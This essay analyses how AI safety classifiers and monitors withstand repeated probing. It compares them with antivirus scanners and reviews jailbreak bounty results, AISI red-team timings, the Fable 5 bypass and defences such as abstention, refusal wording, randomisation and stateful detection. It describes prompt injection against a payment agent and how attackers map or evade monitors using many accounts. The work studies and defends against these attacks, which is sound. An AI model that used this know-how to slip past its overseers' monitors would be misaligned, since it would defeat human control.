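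These tests probably overstate how well scanners work. A laboratory can use only malware that somebody has already found, so its tests leave out the most successful malware, which nobody has found yet. The laboratory also can't tell which malware was tested against scanners before release, so the results don't show how much worse scanners do against it. A scanner that detects 99% of a broad collection of malware could still have a much lower detection rate in the first hours of a carefully tested attack.

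Cheap, private testing didn't make scanners useless. The scanners had changed, and it may also have helped that many criminals never tested, or reused old files, like the spammers who kept sending messages that SpamAssassin had caught for years.

### What scanner companies changed

For malware authors testing in private, the biggest change came when antivirus companies moved part of the detection decision to their own servers. A counter-antivirus service that keeps its scanners disconnected from those servers gives customers an incomplete verdict, but connecting them may reveal the test to the antivirus company. Scan4you kept its scanners disconnected for most files but connected them to check web addresses, which helped investigators find the service.

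Of the files that Panda missed offline, it caught 73% when it scanned them again online, and it had stopped 98% by the end of the test. This suggests that a malware author who relied on an offline copy would have been wrong about most of the files that seemed to escape detection. The online detection rate is probably lower for malware that has been tested this way, because changes that get a file past the local scanner may also help it past the servers.

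Server-side decisions are also easier to change. A company has to wait for each customer's computer to download new signatures, but it can change a cloud verdict for everyone at once. A malware author's test result may therefore be worthless a day later, even if the company never noticed the test.

Antivirus companies also began to rely more on what a file does after it starts. A criminal can change a program's appearance many times without changing its purpose, but a program that steals card numbers still has to access them. According to AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Tests*, the newer version of its File Detection Test runs any file that the scanner misses, to give features such as behavioural protection a chance to detect it.

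Detecting malware by its behaviour has two drawbacks. First, the malware is already running when the scanner flags it. AVLab reports that products take an average of 24 seconds to deal with a threat, which may be long enough to lose some data. Second, legitimate programs also do things that look suspicious. A backup program, for example, reads every file on the disk, so a scanner that reacts to behaviour can raise damaging false alarms. For this reason, AV-Comparatives tests for false alarms as well as protection (*Consumer Malware Protection Test September 2025*, 2025).

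The third change was that scanner makers began to learn from the files their products encountered in use. When a product reports a suspicious file from one customer's computer, its maker can protect all its other customers, and sites like VirusTotal share such files among competing companies. Many products also share technology directly. Among the products AV-Comparatives tests, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE all use Bitdefender's scanning engine. An improvement to a shared engine benefits every product that uses it, but malware that evades the engine also gets past one layer of protection in all of them.

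Learning from submissions works best against malware that spreads widely, because an early victim's copy can protect later victims. It helps much less against malware that a gang writes for a single company. Unless that company's own scanner flags something unusual, the attack may be over before anyone else has a copy to submit.

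## How have the classifiers that guard language models held up?

The classifier that guards a chatbot runs on the company's servers, where the company can log every attempt to get past it. Someone who wants the chatbot's help with a weapon therefore can't test requests in private, as a malware author can test files against a purchased virus scanner. But they still find out whether a request was blocked, and can try again. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published several tests of how much work it takes to get past such a classifier, and outside testers have added their own.

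### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which the company calls a constitution. In Anthropic's example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn the list into training data. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers multiply these examples by translating and rewording them and by imitating known jailbreaks, and they add harmless requests written by contractors. They then train an existing language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. They don't need to collect real requests for help with weapons, and they can generate new data when the policy changes, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology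 classifier in August 2026. The list's permitted categories matter as much as its forbidden ones because they teach the classifier which chemistry questions to allow.

A classifier can judge the request, the answer or both together. The first system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The second one worked while the chatbot was still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated the probability that the whole answer would turn out to be harmful, given the k tokens so far:

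p(y = 1 | t_1, …, t_k)

Here y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as this estimate passed the threshold, so the highest estimate decided the outcome. Longer harmless answers therefore had more chances to trigger a false alarm. The classifier also had no access to the request, and some answers look harmless without it, so the 2026 successor reads the whole exchange.

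These classifiers are partly public. Users see the verdicts, and Anthropic publishes the training method and some of the policy but keeps the weights secret. Sharma and colleagues also say they "omit certain details to preserve system security". OpenAI guards its models in a similar way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic such as biology, and a second one that needs more compute examines only the conversations that are.

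### Three tests of the first version

In early 2025, Anthropic reported three tests of its first system. The tests used different attackers and at least two different sets of classifiers.

| Test | Attackers | Cost to ordinary users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants over two months | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic refused | No universal jailbreak |
| Improved version | 10,000 machine-written prompts | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
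| Public demonstration | 339 counted participants over seven days | Not reported | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the prototype test, participants had to find one approach that made Claude answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 and received 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. When they required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

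The prototype did well partly because it refused 44% of chatbot traffic, a rate no company could accept in a general-purpose chatbot. This gave it some of the same advantage as Lowd and Meek's password-like classifier, which withstood probing by flagging almost everything.

The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in how the researchers scored answers, so those answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error, which had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier correctly flagged the answer. A real attacker would still have received that text.

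Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help someone carrying out a process with many steps. Their best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step needs a detailed answer and has an independent 60% chance of getting one, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This figure probably overstates the classifier's protection, because a determined person could look up a missing step elsewhere or try another jailbreak on it. The researchers' own model, which they call illustrative, gives some credit for partial answers, so its estimate is higher.

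The improved version, this time aimed at chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and it fixed the excessive refusals. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for Claude's answers.

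Nobody adapted the 10,000 prompts in that test to the classifier's verdicts. Some were types of prompt the researchers had left out of the training data, which makes the 4.4% figure more impressive. But the figure still applies to an adversary who chooses every attack in advance.

The public demonstration let people adapt their attempts. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to make the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

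Two features of the demonstration made the attackers' task easier. They could see from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers. A real attacker, though, would not have to stop after seven days. The demonstration shows that a classifier can block more than 95% of a large set of prepared attacks and still fail within a week when thousands of people can try it and adjust their attacks.

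### What the successor changed

Cunningham and colleagues first attacked the old design and found two kinds of weakness, both caused by judging requests and answers separately. Having one classifier read the whole exchange made both weaknesses harder to exploit but took 50% more compute. The two-stage arrangement reduced the compute because the heavier classifier read only what the lighter one passed on.

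In the final version, a linear probe replaces the separate language model as the first stage. The probe reads Claude's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes each token. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as SpamAssassin adds up the scores of its rules. Because Claude has already calculated the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also smooth the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to stop a harmless answer.

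The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier trained from a small Claude model. The system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination worked better than either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. Combining them may also make the monitor harder to imitate. Outsiders can't see Claude's activations, so a substitute they train on text alone lacks the probe's main source of information. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this, and a substitute could still learn from the monitor's verdicts.

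Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four systems. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per million attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
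| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions, even at half the detail.

The final version has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but one attack is weak evidence. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence is better for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. The reduction in computation is far too large to be due to chance.

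Refusals fell from 0.38% for the system published in 2025 to 0.05% for the final version. Most of that fall probably came from changes other than the new design, such as different thresholds, training data and models, because the rebuilt old design in the table refused only 0.073%.

The testers used Claude much as a customer would, submitting requests and seeing the results without access to the classifiers' weights. In the 2025 prototype test, the researchers also described the system's architecture to them. In the later rounds, testers received sample questions with the rubrics used to grade the answers. This was fairly generous query access, and the classifiers performed well under it. The results don't show how much of that protection would remain if the weights leaked.

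They also don't cover the most skilled attackers. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty programme had found none that drew fully detailed answers to every question.

### What independent testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that tries to break AI companies' safeguards and reports the results to the companies. The team's leader said in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that every leading model the team had tested was vulnerable. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months.

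AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of such testing. According to Computer Weekly, AISI found that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak grew from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, though protection still varied widely between systems.

Davies credits this progress to investment in safeguards. Models' capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. The difference between five hours and 10 minutes fits Davies's explanation, since companies have concentrated their strongest classifiers on biological and similar weapons.

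These are the best independent figures, and they indicate that classifiers and related safeguards have made jailbreaks much harder to find, even for professional testers. But seven hours of work would hardly discourage a criminal group or a government.

Attacks on these safeguards continued to succeed in 2026. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

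### How much is an hour of red teaming worth?

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Companies often report it in hours, but a large figure such as "over 3,000 hours" may be less reassuring than it sounds. AISI's experts broke some well-defended models in only a few hours, so red teamers must achieve far more per hour in some tests than in others.

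Part of the problem is how companies count hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated hours from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' own reports. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which they warn may be too high because it relies on self-reports. The total for the public demonstration depends on which users are included. Anthropic counted 3,700 hours from the 339 people who passed at least one level, but all 13,960 users spent a total of more than 10,000 hours.

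Total hours also don't show how long each person tried. A hundred people who each try for an hour may all find the same easy ideas and give up before the hard ones. The prototype test's 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant. In the later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, four jailbreaks got answers to every question on the rebuilt old design, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. So the average participant in the first test may have stopped around when success becomes realistic.

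Even if every hour were equally productive, a test with no successes would set only a loose limit. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

If testers find jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3), or about 5%. So 3,000 fruitless hours are good evidence against a rate higher than one per 1,000 hours, but not against a lower one. With only 1,000 fruitless hours, the evidence is equally good only against rates higher than about one per 333 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, 333 hours of work would cost about $33,000, which many adversaries could afford.

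Incentives also matter, because the largest bounties in these programmes were between $15,000 and $35,000, whereas a criminal or a hostile government might value a working jailbreak far more. In the prototype test, participants earned the reward once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to seek more detail. Cunningham and colleagues later paid extra for more detailed answers.

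Automation may soon make human hours a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because software can try thousands of variations unattended. Cunningham and colleagues mainly measure the rate of high-risk attacks per attempt, which avoids some of these problems, but a thousand attempts by a program may teach an attacker less than ten attempts by an expert. A more informative report would give the number of attempts, the money spent, the testers' skill and tools, and the time each successful attack took.

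### Guard models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their classifiers' weights, as Meta did with Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe training a language model with 7 billion parameters to label both requests and answers. They say they released it so that others could adapt it to their needs. A small company that runs a chatbot on its own computers may have no other practical way to get such a classifier.

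OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for similar reasons. It comes in two sizes and works differently from Llama Guard. The developer gives the model a written policy along with the content to be judged, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. Developers can therefore change the rules in minutes without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive.

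The weights of gpt-oss-safeguard are public, but the policy can stay private, and the developer can easily replace it after a leak, somewhat like a cipher's key. The policy is easier to guess than a key, though, because most policies against, say, bomb-making instructions forbid roughly the same things. An adversary could write a plausible policy of their own and get a fair idea of how the model would behave.

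Meta warns in its model card for Llama Guard 3 that the model may be bypassed by adversarial attacks or by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the text that a model reads. Ordinary test results give little idea of the size of this risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of 12 published defences for language models failed over 90% of the time against adaptive attacks, although most had failure rates near zero in their original evaluations.

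Davies also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure is for models that answer questions, so it doesn't show how much publishing a monitor's weights helps attackers. Someone who downloads a chatbot can remove its safeguards or retrain it, whereas someone who downloads Llama Guard gets only a copy to study. The company's own copy stays on its servers and keeps checking messages, and the company may have retrained it on examples that the attacker has never seen.

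To measure how much releasing a monitor's weights weakens it, researchers would have to give one group of testers a guard model's weights and another group only its verdicts, with the same false-positive rate for both. Anthropic's and AISI's published results don't include such a comparison. Until someone makes one, it is safer to assume that a downloadable guard model, like the spam filter SpamAssassin, protects mainly against people who don't study it.

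### Claude Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic's classifiers faced a much harder task when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Earlier classifiers had covered a narrow set of weapons questions, but Fable's also had to cover hacking, where many harmless requests resemble harmful ones. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is an upper limit and counts sessions rather than requests, so it doesn't show how much more often they triggered than the January system, which refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the new safeguards were stricter than ideal.

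Most requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers go to the weaker Claude Opus instead of being refused. This makes false positives less annoying, so Anthropic can set a lower threshold for flagging. It also limits what a flagged user can obtain. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers kept handing those tasks to Opus.

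Before the release, one outside tester tried harmful hacking requests one at a time, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could keep trying for 400 turns and go back whenever it was blocked. SC Media reported that this attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple and differed from those in the first test, so the gap between zero and 5.4% indicates only roughly how much an attacker gains by adapting. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is stronger evidence that the new safeguards helped.

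A public bounty programme drew roughly 100,000 attempts, representing an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported that AISI made progress towards a universal one during only a brief initial period of testing the model.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to it because of a reported bypass of its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The report came from Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and its partners had already tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

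How serious the bypass was depends on whether other models could do the same. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It said the bypass reached only requests that were probably harmless and were blocked as a safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other people with access to the report could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic is right, the wide margin worked as intended, because the classifier's mistake gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

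Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The repair took less than three weeks, much less time than passed between SpamAssassin's early releases. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

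Later models follow the same approach. The system card for Fable 5.1 says that Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, yet reduced false positives below Fable 5's level at launch. It reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, but this does not rule out less serious ones.

For Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the handling of a flagged request now depends on its type. According to Anthropic's help page, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8, and attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a block may have nothing to do with what the user typed. Each answer has a label showing which model wrote it, which gives some indication of which classifier flagged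 the request. The label helps honest users understand what happened, but it also gives anyone probing the system slightly more information than a bare refusal would.

The classifier's decision may also come to depend on which account sends a request. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic says that its efforts to block fewer legitimate requests include "factoring in a range of account trust signals". A result from one account would then be a less reliable guide to how the classifier will treat the same request from another, as with Gmail's use of sender reputation.

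## Can a defender limit what repeated queries reveal?

To limit what repeated queries reveal, a defender can have the monitor withhold some answers, add some randomness to its answers, or watch for people who seem to be testing it. The defender can also keep changing the monitor, so that what an adversary has learned goes out of date.

### Saying less

Suppose a bank's fraud filter gives each transaction a risk score and accepts those below a threshold. The filter may abstain on 30% of transactions, sending them to human review, and the bank must choose which ones. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares two rules. Under random abstention, the filter abstains with 30% probability regardless of the score. Under near-boundary abstention, it abstains whenever the score is within a fixed distance of the threshold, chosen so that the rule covers 30%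 of ordinary transactions.

An attacker who already knows the threshold will try to get approval for a transaction that scores just below it. Random abstention hardly slows this attack, because each attempt has a 70% chance of getting an answer, so three attempts produce at least one acceptance 97.3% of the time. Near-boundary abstention stops this attack, because the filter never accepts a transaction that close to the threshold.

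For someone who is still looking for the boundary, the effects are reversed. A random abstention tells them nothing, while a near-boundary abstention tells them that they are close. Gaikwad works out roughly how many queries this person needs to copy the monitor:

- with random abstention, d / ε
- with near-boundary abstention, d log(1/ε)

Here ε is the share of inputs on which the copy may disagree with the monitor, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the monitor's type of classifier is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers of that type can label in every possible combination. For a linear classifier, it is one more than the number of features. Both formulas leave out constants and some slowly growing factors. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, they give about 10,000 queries for random abstention and about 660 for near-boundary abstention.

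That gap is a worst case that arises only for some mixes of inputs, where ordinary verdicts do little to narrow down the boundary. For linear classifiers and inputs that roughly follow a bell curve, the two rates are about the same. The gap also disappears in the fraud example, because an adversary facing a single threshold can halve the range of possible values with each ordinary verdict, whichever rule the bank uses. A wide band also gives some protection against people who are still learning the boundary, because they struggle to locate it more precisely than the band's width.

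Gaikwad also simulated an attacker who knew the boundary and had 50 queries per trial. The attacker succeeded in all 200 trials when the classifier always answered, in all 200 when it abstained at random 30% of the time, and in none when it abstained near the boundary. The last result was guaranteed because Gaikwad made the abstention band as wide as the region the attacker was allowed to use. That band covered about 90% of the test inputs. If it had been limited to 30% of inputs, the classifier would still have answered in part of the attacker's region.

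A bank could mix the two rules, but doing so quickly weakens the protection. If the filter applied the random-abstention rule to a tenth of its decisions and the near-boundary rule to the rest, someone who knew the threshold would need about 14 attempts on average to get an acceptance. Gaikwad concludes that no single fixed rule works well against both adversaries for the difficult mixes of inputs, but leaves open whether a rule that changes with the query history could.

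The choice is easier when a monitor's rules are public. The defender might as well abstain near the boundary, because adversaries who have read the rules have little left to learn from an abstention. But abstaining can be expensive when it means human review. If a chatbot company sent 30% of a million requests to human reviewers who spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take 10,000 hours. Abstaining by passing doubtful requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, is much cheaper.

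Advice on how to change a verdict may be the most harmful thing a monitor can add to it. In Gaikwad's experiments on seven classification tasks, one adversary saw only verdicts, while another also received the nearest input that would have got the opposite verdict. The second adversary needed 5 to 200 times fewer queries to make a copy that matched the original's verdicts 98% of the time. Both sent random queries, and the advantage was smaller on the one task where Gaikwad tried a cleverer verdict-only method.

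### What a refusal message gives away

But honest users often need some explanation. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that use tools such as email and online banking. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out and returns a message if it blocks the action. The agent can use the message to correct its mistake, but an attacker who can see the conversation can read it too.

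In their example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment to match a notice from the landlord, but an attacker has altered the notice to send the money to a different account. If the monitor reports only that it can't complete the request, the attack fails but the rent payment isn't updated. If it explains which check the payment failed, the attacker learns what to fake next. Man and colleagues want the monitor to reply that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then fix the payment, and the attacker learns nothing useful.

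During development, the monitor played against an AI attacker that read every message, using 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a harmless goal and a harmful one in the same setting. When the attacker exploited a message or the monitor blocked something harmless, another model revised the monitor's written instructions, but the monitor's weights stayed the same.

Man and colleagues then tested several versions with one agent, on tasks that had played no part in the training.

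| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations, with hand-written rules on what to reveal | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Learned decisions and explanations | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The hand-written rules already prohibited the monitor from revealing how it detected attacks. Even so, its explanations raised the attackers' success rate by 9 points and the share of tasks completed by only 1.5 points. The learned version was almost as safe as the fixed message and let the agent finish many more tasks.

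That version changed the monitor's decisions as well as its messages. To separate the two effects, Man and colleagues gave a stronger monitor the learned decisions and compared a fixed message with the learned messages. Attack success was about the same, at 22.6% and 22.1%, but the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 60.1% with the fixed message to 86.1% with the learned ones. So a monitor can explain a refusal without making attacks more successful, at least against the attacker they used.

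Across three agents, the full system reduced attack success from 78.4% to 14.1%, compared with 55.0% for the best alternative they tested. But they trained each version only once, and the attacker adapted only during each attempt. They acknowledge that someone who studied the finished monitor at length might find other weaknesses.

### Public rules and secret coin flips

A monitor can also keep part of its logic secret by choosing randomly between two classifiers. The defender publishes both classifiers and the probability of using each, but not which one the monitor picks for a particular input. That pick is the closest thing a classifier has to a cipher's key. The monitor picks again for every verdict, so a leaked record of past picks doesn't help an attacker predict the next one.

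The protection can be slight, however. Vorobeychik and Li consider an attacker who prepares an input to get past one of two classifiers, each of which the monitor uses half the time. If the monitor picks the classifier the attacker prepared for, the attack succeeds. If it picks the other, the attack fails only when the two classifiers disagree, which happens on a share Δ of inputs. The chance of success is therefore

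½ + ½(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2

If the classifiers disagree on 40% of inputs, the attack succeeds 80% of the time instead of always. But accurate classifiers rarely disagree, and if each is wrong on 2% of inputs, the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. An attacker who finds an input that both classifiers miss always succeeds.

Vorobeychik and Li also find that randomising is rarely worthwhile against indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, where the attacker doesn't tailor each input. The defender usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier.

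Randomness is more useful for deciding which inputs get a closer look, and here a defender can gain by announcing the odds. Suppose a company can send any message to a reviewer who always recognises a harmful one. A review costs the company $1, and a harmful message that escapes review costs it $100. The sender gains $10 if a harmful message gets through and loses $90 if the reviewer catches it. With q as the share of messages reviewed, sending a harmful message is a losing bet if

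90q > 10(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 10%. If the company announces that it reviews 11% of messages at random, and the sender believes it, the sender has no reason to send a harmful one. The company pays an average of 11 cents per message for reviews and suffers no harm.

The company does worse without a believable commitment to keep reviewing messages. Once the harmful messages stop, it can save money by quietly ending the reviews, and a sender who expects that will start again. In the only stable outcome of this game, the company reviews 10% of messages and the sender makes 1% of them harmful. That costs the company an average of $1 per message, about nine times as much as when it commits. To get the benefit of committing, the company needs some way to show that it is still doing the reviews, such as an outside audit. It still has to keep the reviewer's random picks secret until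 each message has gone through.

Vorobeychik and Li cite software that used the same idea to plan random patrols for the airport police in Los Angeles. But the argument depends on the size of the penalty. If a sender who is caught loses only $1, the company has to review more than 91% of messages to deter them.

### Keys built into the classifier

Taran and colleagues use a longer-lasting secret, a key that rearranges the pixels of each image before the system classifies it. They suggest giving every copy of a classifier its own key, so each self-driving car, for example, would have a slightly different one.

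They tested the idea on two collections of very simple images. On handwritten digits, an ordinary classifier got 92% to 100% of the attacked images wrong, while the one with a key got 9% to 18% wrong. On pictures of clothing, the strongest attacks produced error rates of about 100% without the key and 12% to 13% with it. The key also made the classifier slightly less accurate on unaltered images. In one of the two designs they tried, its error rate on unaltered clothing pictures rose from 7.5% to 11.5%.

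These results depend on the attacker never seeing the rearranged image inside the system, because Taran and colleagues assume that anyone who saw it could easily work out the key. They left more complex images for later work, along with attacks that don't need access to the classifier's internal calculations. An attacker with only query access would have to use one of those attacks, so the experiments provide little evidence about repeated queries.

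### Asking again

Randomising a monitor's decisions has a serious weakness, because an attacker can resubmit a message until it gets through. Suppose the monitor flags a certain harmful message 95% of the time. If someone submits the message N times, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 99.4% for 100. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

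An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an input to a monitor that always gives the same answer to it. Lucas and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the random numbers in advance and reusing them for every input. They tried this on three published defences for image classifiers and found that most of the protection had come from parts other than the randomness. Two defences were about as strong as before. The third classified 67% of attacked images correctly with fixed random numbers and 88% with fresh ones, but alternating between two fixed sets raised the 67% to 83%.

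Repetition also helps an adversary map the boundary. If the monitor flags an input in 70 of 100 attempts, the adversary can estimate that it flags that input between about 60% and 80% of the time. Repeated verdicts from a randomised monitor therefore give the adversary a rough score. Getting that score takes many queries, so randomness protects best when each query is expensive or risky.

### Noticing the probing

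A person searching for a way past a monitor usually sends many nearly identical inputs. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed looking for that pattern. They pointed out that earlier researchers had assumed a defence must judge each input on its own, although a company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep a record of past inputs.

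A stateful detector reduces each query to a compact summary, compares it with the stored summaries of earlier queries, and reacts if any is too similar. Chen and colleagues' detector kept a separate history for each account and banned an account that triggered it, so an attacker could start again with a new account. *Blacklight* (2020) instead compared queries across all accounts and rejected those that were too similar. In its developers' tests, none of the attacks succeeded.

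In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) tested four stateful defences, including the two above, against attacks that adapted to them. Adapting raised the attacks' success rate from nearly zero against the best defence to almost 100% against all four, on several datasets. The attacks still worked most of the time after the researchers modified the defences.

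Their explanation is that a stateful detector's reactions leak information about the detector. The detector has its own threshold, boundary and visible verdicts, so adding one gives the defender a second monitor with the same basic problem as the first. It also produces false positives because, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes, harmless queries can be very similar to one another. This must be common on chatbots, where people whose harmless request was blocked will often reword it and try again.

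Later designs may do better. *MalProtect* (2023) describes a stateful defence for malware detectors. In most cases, attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against earlier stateful defences, but at most about 18% of the time against MalProtect on the same data. However, these results come from the developers' own tests, and Blacklight had looked even better in its developers' tests.

Stateful detection can also help a language model's monitor catch someone who splits a dangerous project into many small questions, each of which looks harmless. No single answer crosses the monitor's boundary, so a monitor that keeps no record of earlier questions will miss the project. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that splitting a project this way does help people misuse models, and called stateful defences "a promising countermeasure".

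### Rate limits, bans and new accounts

A rate limit caps the number of queries from each account. At 100 queries a day, the 9,000 to 261,000 queries that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically needed would take from 90 days to more than seven years. The defender doesn't need to recognise probing to apply a rate limit, but a strict limit also inconveniences legitimate heavy users.

Bans require the defender to recognise probing, but even unreliable detection can be effective. If each probe has an independent 1% chance of getting the account banned, the chance of sending n probes without a ban is 0.99^n, which is about 61% for 50 probes and 0.7% for 500. An adversary with only one account would almost certainly lose it before finishing a 500-probe search.

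If an attacker can replace detected accounts, a longer search only costs more. At this detection rate, an account lasts about 100 probes on average, so 500 probes use up about five accounts and 9,000 use up about 90. The cost grows in proportion to the number of probes, and how much that matters depends on the price of an account.

Many websites try to prevent fake accounts by sending a code to a phone number. Researchers at the University of Cambridge spent a year tracking the prices of services that get around this check. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reported that a throwaway number typically cost less than 30 cents, and Min's *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (2025) gave a lowest price of 8 cents. At 30 cents each, numbers for the 90 accounts in the example would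 cost $27.

Stricter identity checks make extra accounts more expensive. The Cambridge researchers attributed high verification prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Verification for the United States and Britain was almost as cheap as for Russia. A company that accepts phone numbers from any country benefits little from strict rules in some of them, because an adversary can buy numbers from a cheaper country. If each account also needed a $20 subscription, the 90 accounts would cost about $1,800 more, which might deter an individual but not a well-funded group.

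In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says they wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, not to get past its classifiers, but someone mapping a monitor's boundary could use the same kind of network of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it.

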